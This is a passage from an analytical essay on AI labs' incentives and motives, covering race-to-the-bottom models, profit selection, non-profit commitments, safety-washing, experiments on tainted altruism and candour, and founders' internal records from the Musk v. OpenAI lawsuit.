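Enmity (e) measures how much a lab would mind a rival succeeding *safely*, whatever its reason. A greedy lab would mind losing the profits, and a sincere lab might mind just as much if it thought the rival would use powerful AI to oppress people. The two labs would then have the same e and take the same risks. A lab that worried only about accidents would have an e of 0 and no reason to cut corners, since it would be happy to lose to a careful rival. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which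 similarly says that OpenAI will stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project comes close to building human-level AI first.

The race gets more dangerous when the labs know more about each other's skill. With two labs and μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds. The more skilled lab always wins in this version, but it takes only as much precaution as its lead allows, and that lead is often small. AI companies now publish test scores with most major releases, so this version may be closer to their situation.

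Armstrong and colleagues assume that all the teams are alike, so they don't consider a lab that refuses to cut corners. But their rules can be applied to one. Suppose one of the two labs in the example publicly commits to complete precaution. Its rival then does best with a precaution of about 0.82. The rival wins two races in three, and the chance of disaster is about 12%, compared with 50% when both labs race. The rival is more careful because it now expects to win, so it has more to lose from an accident.

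This is encouraging for anyone who wants a sincere lab to exist, because one lab's restraint makes the race much safer even if no other lab copies its practices, as the race to the top requires. But the careful lab has only a 33% chance of winning. Once its rival has settled on a precaution level of 0.82, it will be tempted to lower its own to 0.7, which would raise that chance to about 61%. It therefore needs a commitment to caution that it can't easily abandon.

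The model leaves out a lot. In it, the race happens only once and precaution always slows a team down, whereas real labs compete year after year and some safety work improves the product. Cooperation could also change the labs' incentives. Felstead lists options such as joint safety testing, shared incident reports and agreements to pause, but warns that fear of antitrust law may deter labs from cooperating.

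### Survival of the profitable

In practice, the careful lab might not survive to compete again, because investors and customers could leave it for its rival. Over time, the industry would fill up with labs that put profit first, even if nobody's motives had changed.

Imagine ten labs, five of which would delay a risky release and five of which wouldn't. Each year, half of the labs that would delay lose their backers. After three years, probably at most one of them is left. Most of the scrupulous labs would have gone out of business, but an observer might conclude that AI executives had grown greedier.

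Some critics think this already describes frontier AI. They argue that only large technology companies and big investors can pay for the computing power that frontier models need, and that those backers want a return. A lab that might shelve a finished model for the public's sake is a worse investment than one that wouldn't, so they invest elsewhere unless the lab acts as if it were maximising profit. On this view, a safety-minded board or policy survives only until it costs the backers a lot. They point to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days, after Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff.

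The argument is strong, but it assumes safety is bad for business. Customers may be willing to pay for it. A bank wants a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak account details, and much of the research that makes models controllable also makes them more useful. Felstead accepts that firms may have a profit motive for safety if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation, though he thinks fierce competition may distort the calculation.

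I think the reply works for only some dangers, because customers pay for safety that protects *them*. A bank will pay to keep its own data secure, but it has little reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same model to design a virus. The catastrophes that safety-focused labs warn about would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. So the market may reward a lab for being reliable but punish it for preventing the worst outcomes.

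Selection also takes time, and some companies can resist it longer than others. The founders' voting majority at Anthropic makes it hard for shareholders to force them to chase profit, although it doesn't stop customers from leaving. Anthropic's commercial success fits both the view that customers pay for safety and the critics' view that only labs that act like profit-maximisers succeed to this degree.

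### Why a founder might limit her own profits

If customers will pay for safety but can't check whether they are getting it, a founder has a reason to restrict her own choices. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, show that even a completely selfish founder might choose to start a non-profit.

In an invented example, parents pay a nursery in advance, and the founder can then save $10 a week per child by hiring worse teachers. The parents may notice but can't prove it in court. For the founder, the guilt or lost reputation from cutting quality would be as bad as losing $7. If she owns an ordinary company, she keeps the $10 and hires the worse teachers. If the nursery is a non-profit, she can't pay herself the $10. She can only spend it on perks such as a nicer office, which are worth $6 to her, so she keeps the good teachers.

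Parents foresee this and will pay $130 a week at the non-profit but only $100 at the ordinary nursery. Good care costs $70 to provide and poor care costs $60. As an ordinary owner, the founder makes $40 by providing poor care and loses $7 in guilt or reputation, which leaves $33. At the non-profit she has $60 left over, which is worth $36 to her as perks, so she does better by giving up her right to the profits.

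Now suppose parents become desperate for childcare and will pay $100 more at either nursery. The ordinary company is then worth $133 to her and the non-profit only $96. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that very profitable firms are unlikely to be non-profits. This may help explain why limits on profit have become harder to maintain as AI has become more valuable. But their model leaves out the need to raise capital, which was OpenAI's stated reason for adding a for-profit arm.

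The commitment only works if the founder can't turn the non-profit into an ordinary company after the customers have paid. Such conversions happen in the United States, particularly among hospitals, but the law restricts how the profits can be used. A lab gives its early supporters very little protection if it limits its profits before it has any and removes the limit once it becomes profitable.

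Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does not cap anyone's profits, so it does little to weaken the founders' incentive to make money. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fits the theory better. Glaeser and Shleifer say non-profits often fill their boards with people who can't enjoy the perks or don't want them, and Anthropic's trustees roughly fit that description. But the trustees protect the public only if the founders can't overrule them.

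Firms can also earn trust through outside certification. Diamond sellers, for example, don't need to be non-profits because buyers can rely on certificates from the Gemological Institute of America, a non-profit. Outside evaluators could do the same for AI models if the labs didn't control what the evaluators could see and say.

### When a sacrifice is informative

The nursery founder's $7 could represent guilt or fear for her reputation, and the theory works either way. So a limit on profits shows that a founder wants people to trust her, but doesn't prove that she cares about them. A limit can reveal what she cares about only if an opportunist wouldn't accept it.

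Economists call an act like this a costly signal. It has to cost an opportunist more than a sincere person, and the reward for being trusted has to lie between the two costs.

Suppose a lab would gain $3 billion in business and recruits if people believed that it put safety first. To convince them, it can sign a binding agreement that lets outsiders block dangerous releases. Signing would cost a sincere lab $2 billion, since it would have held back many of the blocked models anyway, and an opportunistic lab $5 billion, since it would have sold them all. Only the sincere lab would gain by signing, so people can trust any lab that signs.

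If the reward for being trusted rises to $6 billion, the opportunist signs too, and the signature no longer distinguishes the two kinds of lab. The more customers and recruits are willing to pay for safety, the more a lab has to give up to be convincing. The signal also fails if a lab can cancel the agreement at any time, because an opportunist can then sign, collect the reward, and leave when a valuable release comes along. In both cases the sincere lab is as sincere as before, but outsiders can't distinguish it from an opportunist.

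Glaeser and Shleifer don't develop a signalling model, but they say that one would be easy to build, and that non-profit status matters even more when outsiders can't easily tell whether a founder is altruistic. Applying the idea to an AI company's actual sacrifices requires estimating what the same acts would have cost a lab that only wanted money.

### From greenwashing to safety-washing

A lab that doesn't want to make a real sacrifice can try to look careful instead. Safety-washing means presenting an activity as safety work, or a company as safe, when the company's conduct doesn't fully support that description. The closest thing to a theory of it comes from research on greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how well they treat the environment.

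Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwashing as disclosing good news about a company's record while withholding the bad, to create an overly favourable image. The company doesn't lie. The cruise line Royal Caribbean, for instance, advertised its advanced wastewater treatment systems but had installed them on only 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest. Between 1995 and 2003, electric utilities in a voluntary US government reporting programme reported cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions while their total emissions rose. The rules let them report only their successful projects. Utilities that stayed out of the programme reduced their emissions.

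In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a firm has two activities, each of which turns out well or badly. The manager may or may not know the results. He can publish or hide what he knows, but he can't make anything up. If he knows of one success and one failure but publishes only the success, he is greenwashing. An activist investigates such reports and sometimes catches him, which costs the firm money.

The same model can describe a lab that runs two safety tests on a new AI system and gets one good result and one bad one. Suppose the good result adds $2 billion more to the lab's value than the bad one, so the lab gains at most $2 billion by hiding the bad result. If outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering this and exposure would cost the lab $5 billion, the expected penalty is only $0.5 billion, and hiding the result may pay. The chance of discovery would have to be at least 40% to ensure that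 hiding the result doesn't pay on average.

Firms with middling reputations are the most tempted to greenwash. If people already expect the worst of a firm, admitting a failure does it little harm, so it publishes everything. A firm with an excellent reputation gains little from reporting one more success and loses a lot by admitting a failure, so it publishes nothing. Pressure from activists reduces greenwashing, but it also leads some of the better firms to disclose nothing instead of disclosing more. Critics of AI labs may likewise end up with fewer safety reports if they punish the labs that publish imperfect ones and ignore the labs that publish none. Lyon and Maxwell say activists have made this mistake before, when BP drew more anger for its green advertising than Exxon did for denying climate change.

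A firm can also protect itself by staying ignorant of its own record. If outsiders know that a company measures its pollution, they take its silence as bad news, so a manager may prefer not to measure. In the model, a firm with a mixed record comes closer to full disclosure as outsiders become surer that it knows its own results. Requiring AI labs to run dangerous-capability tests might therefore improve honesty even without a rule about publishing the results, as long as the public knew that the tests had taken place.

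*The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016) describes research which found that pressure from civil society and the spread of global norms of transparency were key influences on whether companies disclosed selectively. *Brownwashing* (University of Michigan News) reports on another study, which found that greenwashing was more common among growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval for new projects. Frontier AI labs are growing very fast and care a great deal about regulation, so this evidence is a reason to read their safety announcements with some suspicion.

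### Why talk and action come apart

The manager in Lyon and Maxwell's model knows about the failure and chooses to hide it. Sociologists have described other ways an organisation's words can come to differ from its conduct, some of which don't require anyone to hide anything.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. Those structures may have little to do with the daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called "decoupling". A factory's no-smoking signs, for example, help protect it from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone obeys them. An AI lab could likewise have a safety board and a published policy because respectable labs have them. The people who decide on releases might then carry on as before, with everyone involved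 thinking that someone else was using the policy.

Decoupling also complicates the claim that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices. Boxenbaum explains in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that organisations in the same field tend to grow alike as structures spread among them, but that their production work need not change to match. Three labs with similar safety policies may therefore have copied the documents without copying the practice.

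In *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986), the Swedish management professor Nils Brunsson argues that organisations win support by reflecting the incompatible demands people make of them. They set up units that disagree with each other, and they offer talk to some people, decisions to others and products to others. He calls this hypocrisy. A lab could satisfy worried legislators with speeches about danger and customers with a faster model. The talk then takes the place of action, because people who have heard the right speech may stop asking for anything else.

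Brunsson doesn't think this is always bad. According to Government Executive's *Organizational Hypocrisy* (2006), he thinks it might be the only way organisations can operate. That seems right for a city council that must please both drivers and cyclists. But a speech does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so his view is less comforting when applied to a lab whose critics fear one.

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen are more hopeful. They argue that when a company announces ideals it doesn't yet live up to, which they call "aspirational talk", the talk can improve its conduct. Employees quote the ideal in meetings, journalists ask about it, and managers find it awkward to do the opposite. Critics who attack every gap between words and deeds may therefore lead companies to promise less. But Christensen et al. acknowledge in *Timely hypocrisy* that accusations of hypocrisy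 are also useful, because they allow people to resist the powerful and challenge empty talk.

A lab can honestly talk about its aspirations only if listeners can tell that they are aspirations. A lab that often fails to put safety first may be truthful in saying "We are trying to become a company that puts safety first", but its claim would be false if it said "We put safety first", even if the slogan does some good inside the lab.

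### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose a lab's policy requires its safety team to finish testing every model before release, but the lab releases one before testing is finished. All four explanations could fit, but each would lead an investigator to look for different things.

If the lab was safety-washing, somebody knew about a bad result and left it out of the public report. An investigator should compare the internal results with the published ones. It would also suggest safety-washing if the lab became more open whenever outsiders were likely to find out anyway.

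Under decoupling, the lab may be hiding nothing. The investigator would find that the safety team wrote its reports and that nobody with authority over releases read them, or that no report had ever changed a release date. If Brunsson is right about the lab, we should expect its statements about safety to become more emphatic just when its conduct disappoints the people who care about safety, and those people to reduce their pressure in response.

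Aspirational talk takes longer to test, because the gap between a lab's words and its conduct should narrow over years. An investigator could look for internal arguments that someone won by citing a public promise. The aspirational explanation becomes less plausible if the lab keeps postponing the date for meeting its ideal, or lowers the ideal to match what it already does. Even if the gap narrows, the talk may not be the cause, since a new law could have forced the lab to improve.

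More than one explanation can be true of the same lab. Its researchers may treat a policy as an aspiration they are working towards while its marketing team uses it to win customers.

None of these theories is enough to establish what a particular lab is like. Nobody has measured Anthropic's enmity towards OpenAI, and in the race model, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 changes the outcome from complete safety to a 50% chance of disaster. The selection argument is about which labs tend to survive, and an unusual lab may hold out for a long time, especially if its founders are stubborn and its products sell. Even a sincere lab that has never compromised on safety may not have faced a rival that made caution a competitive disadvantage.

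## Experiments on judging motives and on biased judgement

Daniel Pallotta's company organised fund-raising events that raised more than $305 million over nine years for causes such as research on AIDS and breast cancer. But the company was for-profit, and Pallotta earned nearly $400,000 a year. When the public found out, the criticism was so heavy that the company soon collapsed. Pallotta said that donations from one annual event then fell from $71 million to $11 million, so the charities lost far more than his salary had cost them.

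A safety-focused lab is in a similar position because it makes money from work it says is good for everyone. Outsiders may condemn its staff for having mixed motives even when the staff are honest about them. The staff, even if honest, may also misjudge the dangers of their own products because they have so much to gain. These are separate mistakes, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

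### When some good looks worse than none

*Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) tested whether Pallotta's critics were reacting to something more general than the size of his salary. In the first experiment, 162 adults read about a man who volunteers for several hours a week at a woman's workplace, only because he wants to win her affection. Some participants read that she works at a homeless shelter, and others that she works at a coffee shop. Participants rated the man as less moral when he volunteered at the shelter (4.75 on a scale from 1 to 9) than at the coffee shop (5.62), even though his selfish motive was the same and his work at the shelter also helped the homeless.

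A third group read both stories and rated the two men about equally moral. These participants also said the shelter work did more good, which people who read only one story had not clearly recognised. So the effect seems to depend on seeing one case in isolation.

It can also cost charities money. In the second experiment, 93 adults chose between two fund-raisers. One charged a flat $10,000, while the other, Daniel, took 5% of what he raised but often raised more. Participants who imagined running a charity gave up about $173,000 on average before they would hire Daniel, compared with about $59,000 for those who imagined running a corporation.

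Newman and Cain think that people judge selfishness against different alternatives depending on whether it also does good. When somebody profits from a good deed, observers imagine the same deed without the profit and judge him worse by comparison. When somebody is merely selfish, it doesn't occur to them that he could have been generous. The third experiment tested this with a department-store owner called Mulberry, who spends millions on either a donation to a children's hospital or advertising, in both cases to attract more customers. Half the participants also read a reminder that he could have spent the money the other way.

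Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated this experiment with 501 people chosen to match the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, and registered their analysis plan in advance. The average ratings of Mulberry, out of 9, were:

| What participants read | Original (145 people) | Replication (501 people) |
|---|---|---|
| He gave to the hospital | 5.70 | 5.28 |
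| He bought advertising | 6.34 | 6.76 |
| He gave, but could have advertised | 6.53 | 6.56 |
| He advertised, but could have given | 5.49 | 5.58 |

In the original study, the difference between the first two rows fell just short of statistical significance. In the replication it was 0.84 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. In both studies, a short reminder reversed the ranking.

People who argue about AI labs also compare them with different alternatives. A critic may compare Anthropic with a lab that does the same safety research and sells nothing, while a defender may compare it with a lab that sells the same models and does no safety research. Both can be sincere and describe the company accurately, but the critic will think worse of it. Which comparison is fair depends on what would have happened otherwise, and the ratings of Mulberry don't show that.

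Using these results to defend companies with mixed motives is a problem, because participants were judging purely selfish people whose acts happened to help others. The man at the shelter is there only for the woman, and Mulberry gives the money because he wants good publicity. People might be kinder to a lab whose leaders want both safety and money.

Newman and Cain's last experiment comes closer, because participants read about a real campaign and were told nothing about motives. The clothing company Gap had pledged half the profits from certain products to fight diseases such as AIDS and malaria. The 206 participants each read one of four descriptions of the company. Those who read only about the donation gave Gap 7.12 for morality. Those who also read that Gap kept the other half gave it 5.93, about the same as those who read nothing about the campaign. On a measure that combined liking,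 trust and willingness to buy, those who read that Gap kept half rated it lower than those who read nothing about the campaign, at 5.16 against 5.74. Adding a reminder that Gap didn't have to donate at all brought both scores most of the way back up.

### What admitting the interest changes

Earlier research by Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier, two marketing professors, suggests that a company should be open about its profits, although the Gap result might suggest the opposite. They surveyed 160 students at a university on the American West Coast. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Perception of Deception*, the students suspected deception only when they heard about a company's altruistic goals but not its profit-seeking ones, and not all of them were sensitive to this. Coppock (2003) concluded that when social responsibility benefits a company, its best strategy may be to say so.

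These findings are compatible if people react differently when a company admits its interest than when they learn about it from someone else. Participants in the Gap experiment read about the profits in a description taken from Wikipedia, not in a statement by Gap. Forehand and Grier's experiment fits this explanation. They varied how obvious a company's benefit was and which motive it stated publicly. People thought worst of the company when the benefit was obvious but it claimed to be acting purely for the public.

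Hafenbrädl's *Social Rewards Protection Theory* (2026) tested admission more thoroughly, in six experiments with 4,732 people. He proposes that people reserve praise, trust and status for those who make some sacrifice to do good. Anyone who seems to claim these rewards without making a sacrifice looks like a cheat. If that is right, people should stop objecting once the person makes clear that he isn't claiming any credit.

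He first returned to the volunteer with a crush. Among 798 participants, the man at the shelter again scored lower than the man at the coffee shop (4.63 against 5.33, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations). In a new version of the story, the woman asks him in an interview why he wants to work there, and he tells her he only wants to date her. The two men then scored 5.07 and 5.09. In this version other people still think he enjoys the work for its own sake, but he has been honest with the person whose good opinion he wanted. For a lab that wants the public's trust, the equivalent would be telling the public about its commercial interests, since telling its investors would not correct what the public believes.

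Another experiment, with 601 people, was about a hotel owner who cares only about money and cleans up a beach because his guests expect it. He scored 6.53 if he advertised the clean-up and 6.98 if he told almost nobody. An owner who instead renovated his kitchen scored 7.15. So people didn't clearly hold the clean-up against him unless he sought credit for it. Silence is a poor option for an AI lab, however, because outsiders need to know what its safety tests found.

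The most useful experiment for judging labs is about raising money. Its 1,195 participants read about Alex, who owns a small drug company and expects a new drug to earn $7 million in three years. She also plans to give the drug away in poor countries, where it would save thousands of lives a year. She borrows the development money from rich investors at a fixed rate and guarantees the loans with her own property, so the investors get back the same amount however much she earns.

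Alex scores 6.32 for morality when she stresses the free drugs and leaves out her profit. She scores 7.45 when she has no plan to give anything away and talks only about profit. She scores highest, 7.99, when she tells the investors about both the free drugs and the profit, even though she has the same two aims and saves the same number of lives as when she leaves out the profit.

Unlike the hotel owner, Alex could easily want both things. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that people can't stand mixed motives. Participants thought well of a profitable good deed as long as Alex was open about the profit, but they disliked a pitch that hid half of her plans. Daniela Amodei's statement on the day of the share sale, that Anthropic's founders want both economic value and things that are good for people, resembles the pitch in which Alex mentions both aims.

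### Hypocrites who own up

The psychologist Jillian Jordan and three colleagues at Yale had already found something similar about hypocrisy. They argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of bad behaviour falsely signals that they behave well themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the five studies.

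In the first study, 619 people read stories about cheating, missed deadlines and similar failings. They thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. In the second study, condemning a misdeed improved someone's reputation more than saying "I don't do that". People also thought worse of a character who downloaded music illegally and condemned the practice than of one who did it and lied about it.

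If this holds for companies, a lab that calls its rivals reckless makes a stronger claim about its own caution than one that only calls itself careful. The public would also blame that lab more if it turned out to be as reckless as its rivals.

The fourth study is the most relevant to labs. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemn something and admit that they sometimes do it themselves. Participants thought no worse of them than of people who did the same thing and condemned nobody. In the last study, however, participants did not forgive hypocrites who admitted to a different but equally serious misdeed instead.

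A lab that warns of catastrophe while building the technology is in some ways an honest hypocrite, since everyone can see that it builds AI. People may still dislike what it does, but on this evidence they have less reason to feel deceived. They can less easily see how the lab chooses between safety and revenue when the two conflict. If the lab falsely claims that safety always comes first, it has to admit that it sometimes puts revenue first in order to correct the claim. Admitting that AI is dangerous, or that it had a security breach or ran a test badly, isn't enough.

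*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* explains hypocrisy in terms of the false signals people send to others. O'Connor, Effron and Lucas discuss the rival theory that hypocrisy means enjoying moral benefits one doesn't deserve in *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*. These benefits might include feeling better about oneself after a private act of charity. Under this theory, an executive whose safety work gave her too high an opinion of herself could be a hypocrite even if she never boasted about it.

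In an experiment by Hafenbrädl, participants judged people who did good to improve their reputation much more harshly than people who did good to think well of themselves. He gave 401 people at a European business school short descriptions of good deeds, such as giving blood or returning a lost wallet, and varied the reason for each. People who did good to win praise, popularity, trust or status scored lower for morality than someone who had just bought two novels or gone for a hike. People who did good to think of themselves as highly moral scored about the same as the book buyer and the hiker.

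### How far candour goes

All of those results come from people rating characters in stories, with no money at stake. Hafenbrädl's last experiment used small amounts of real money. Each of 1,522 people had 30 cents and could send some of it to a partner. The amount sent was tripled, and the partner decided how much to return, so it made sense to send more to a partner who seemed trustworthy.

The partners had earlier had a chance to give a small bonus to charity. Some gave it at once. Others refused, and some of those then gave after the researchers offered them a larger bonus for doing so. Most partners could choose whether to mention the less flattering part in a message. The table compares what people sent after learning about their partner with what they had been willing to send before:

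| What people learned about their partner | Average change |
|---|---|
| Gave to charity for a bonus, and mentioned only the gift | −5.6 cents |
| Gave to charity for a bonus, and admitted it | −2.6 cents |
| Refused to give, and didn't mention it | −4.6 cents |
| Refused to give, and admitted it | −6.8 cents |
| Gave without a bonus, and said so | +0.9 cents |
| Nothing about any donation | +1.1 cents |

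Admitting the bonus roughly halved the loss of trust. A partner who had done some good for money did best to say so, though people still trusted him less than a partner they knew nothing about. Partners who had refused to give at all lost more trust by admitting it.

Honesty about its interests probably helps a lab only when it has also done something good. People may react fairly well to "We delayed this model for safety, and the delay also helped us sell to banks", but probably not to "We skipped the last round of tests because a rival was ahead", even though the public has more need to hear the second statement. A lab that fears a bad reaction has a reason to say that safety comes first instead of accurately describing when it doesn't.

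The fund-raising experiment also counts against the view that openness solves the problem. The people choosing a fund-raiser knew that Daniel worked for profit and saw how much he would earn in each case, but those who imagined running a charity still gave up an average of about $173,000 to avoid him. Hafenbrädl accepts that there is "no quick fix" for people like Pallotta as long as donors regard a fund-raiser's pay as a selfish gain.

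Newman and Cain describe the effect as a bias. Hafenbrädl thinks it makes sense to save praise and trust for people who make sacrifices, because those people are more likely to do good when they don't profit from it. Both seem partly right. Refusing money for a charity because someone else would also gain is hard to defend for anyone who cares about the charity. But people who mark Alex down for hiding her profit have a reasonable objection, so a lab's defenders can't dismiss every complaint about its motives as irrational distaste for money.

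No participant in these experiments judged an AI company. Most were Americans recruited online, along with some students, and Hafenbrädl warns that people in other cultures may not assume that someone who does good is looking for credit. A person who thinks about Mulberry for two minutes may also react differently from a legislator who has followed one lab for years. People minded a hidden interest more than an open one in several different settings, so this finding probably applies to AI companies to some extent, but the exact scores don't measure how much the public trusts any of them.

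### Sincere people with something to gain

The leaders of an AI lab may not know their own motives as well as the volunteer at the shelter, who can tell the woman exactly why he is there. A founder might sincerely believe that she would delay a dangerous release whatever the lab would lose, when she would find a reason not to. If asked about her motives, she would admit to wanting money and say that safety came first. She would seem as candid as the Alex who mentions both motives, but she would be wrong about which came first.

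Ratings of people in stories can't show how common such founders are, because the researchers decide what the characters want. But the ratings do give a modest reason not to rely on sincerity. The raters had nothing to gain by thinking badly of Mulberry and presumably meant what they said, yet in the replication, reading about something else he could have done with the money moved their average rating by more than a point. Most of them probably didn't realize how much their answer depended on that comparison.

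An executive deciding on a release can choose what to compare her plan with. It looks responsible compared with what a careless rival would do, but risky compared with waiting another six months. Both comparisons may be accurate, so she can settle on the one that lets the company ship without lying to herself.

The public's dislike of self-interest might make this worse. Hafenbrädl says this dislike explains the "great lengths" to which leaders go to convince themselves, as well as others, that their good deeds are authentic. If people reward only those whose motives seem pure, a leader benefits from believing that hers are, because she can then persuade others more easily. His experiments don't test this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat an executive's obvious conviction as evidence that money hasn't affected her judgement.

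Disclosing a conflict of interest does much less to correct bias than to prevent deception. In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher honestly estimates a 0.6% chance of a serious accident, just under her lab's limit of 0.7%, when an impartial reading of the evidence would give 0.9%. She tells everyone that she owns shares in the company, so she has deceived nobody, but her estimate doesn't change and the lab still releases the model. Her listeners know in which direction she might be biased, but not by how much. Some will ignore the disclosure, and others will assume that her estimate is off by a factor of ten. They would learn much more from a second estimate by someone who saw the same evidence and owned no shares.

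Experiments on students, consumers or paid advisers would not settle how biased a lab's leaders are, because none of these people are AI executives. An executive may have spent years building a company around the belief that it makes the world safer, which could make them either more careful about the evidence or more attached to the conclusion. A better test would be to give the same safety results to people inside and outside the lab, before anyone knows the release date, and check whether those with more to gain consistently find less to worry about.

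## Inside records, sworn testimony and departing staff

Without such a test, the best clue to what an AI company's leaders wanted is what they wrote when they didn't expect outsiders to read it. Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped found, made public many of its founders' emails and private notes. Very few such documents from Anthropic are public.

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, and Musk gave it about $38 million over the next five years. He later accused Altman and Brockman of turning the charity he had funded into a business. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in January 2026 and quoted many internal records in her order, which is on FindLaw as *Elon MUSK, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel ALTMAN, et al., Defendants*. OpenAI has published other records in its own defence.

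### Google, control and money

The founders agreed in 2015 that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that outperforms people at most paid work. They also agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement". In a private email from November 2015, which OpenAI (2024) published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk doubted the nonprofit form even before the public had heard of it, and replied that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. But nobody in these emails treats the danger as a sales pitch, which is evidence against the charge that OpenAI's founders didn't believe their own warnings.

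They were competitive from the start, though. In February 2016 Musk told Sutskever that OpenAI had to achieve something significant within six to nine months "to show that we are for real". He was worried about DeepMind, Google's AI lab. In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed in order to build safe AGI, including the best AI results every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion, and Musk, one of the largest donors, was giving $5 million a quarter.

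The founders feared Google partly because they worried that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". In the race model described earlier, that fear counts as high enmity, and it gave them as much reason to cut corners as greed would have.

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders wanted a for-profit. On 21 July Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had to be a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit from 2018, and at some point a government project. The founders spent the next weeks arguing about who would own and run the for-profit. Musk wanted to hold more than half of the shares, be chief executive and initially control the board. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation to serve as the new company.

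Five days later Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", on behalf of himself and Brockman. The two had nearly accepted a structure that could have given Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that they hadn't objected sooner because they had let "the idea of financial return" in two or three years drive their decisions during the negotiation. They thought their own shares were good enough, so they hadn't pushed on control.

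People inside an AI company rarely admit to biased judgement this clearly. Sutskever and Brockman believed that whoever controlled AGI might control the future, yet the prospect of owning shares distracted them from asking who that would be. To their credit, they noticed, told the people they were bargaining with, and turned the deal down. If they had claimed on 19 September that the mission came before money, the claim would have been false, though it might have been true a day later.

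They also had doubts about Altman. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and wanted to know how it connected to his political goals. If two co-founders who had worked closely with Altman for almost two years couldn't tell what motivated him, outsiders are unlikely to do much better.

### Brockman's private notes

Musk answered "Honest Thoughts" nine minutes later. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who paid for their startup. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman passed on a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and was his liaison with OpenAI.

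Brockman was also keeping private notes, which Musk's side calls a diary. That September he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms "nukes two things", the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". The first concerns who would control a dangerous technology, and the second concerns money. Both were reasons to refuse Musk, so the note doesn't show which he would have put first if they had conflicted.

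The notes from November 2017 are more awkward for OpenAI. By then, Brockman and Altman had told Musk they wanted to continue with the nonprofit. After talking to Sutskever on 6 November, Brockman recorded their conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". But he thought it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him", and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without him. Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

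Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, said there was substantial evidence that OpenAI's leaders had given Musk "knowingly false assurances", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The judge wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". She was deciding whether the case should go to trial, so she had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, the party resisting dismissal. She found that a jury could reasonably read the notes that way, but did not say that she did.

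OpenAI replied with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). By its account, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to leave for some time, and agreeing not to poach staff. OpenAI says Brockman was explaining to himself why they should refuse. In the next lines, he works out that they could instead truthfully say they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. OpenAI insists that "No one ever lied to Elon".

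That answers the most quoted line well, because a man who writes "then it was a lie" as a reason for not saying something is being scrupulous. It works less well for the line about not being honest "in the end", where Brockman was imagining what Musk could say if they went ahead without him, and thought Musk would be right.

Much therefore depends on what Brockman and Altman told Musk. *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Xu Yuan, 2026) reports that Brockman testified at the trial that he had never committed to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit. The surviving wording partly supports him, because it mostly expresses attitudes and wishes. Altman was "enthusiastic", Brockman "would like to continue", and in January 2018 Brockman wrote that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit. People can say such things sincerely while wanting something else more. OpenAI's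 own extracts show that in November the founders ranked a for-profit with suitable control first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting third. Someone who heard only the assurances would have thought the nonprofit came first. On this evidence, the founders seem more likely to have misled Musk than to have lied to him, but even that depends on conversations that nobody recorded in full.

Both Musk's lawyers and OpenAI quoted the records selectively. Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting in September 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. In the fuller notes of that call, Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that was also a corporation, and told the others that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". OpenAI's longer extracts also have a gap in the middle of the November entry.

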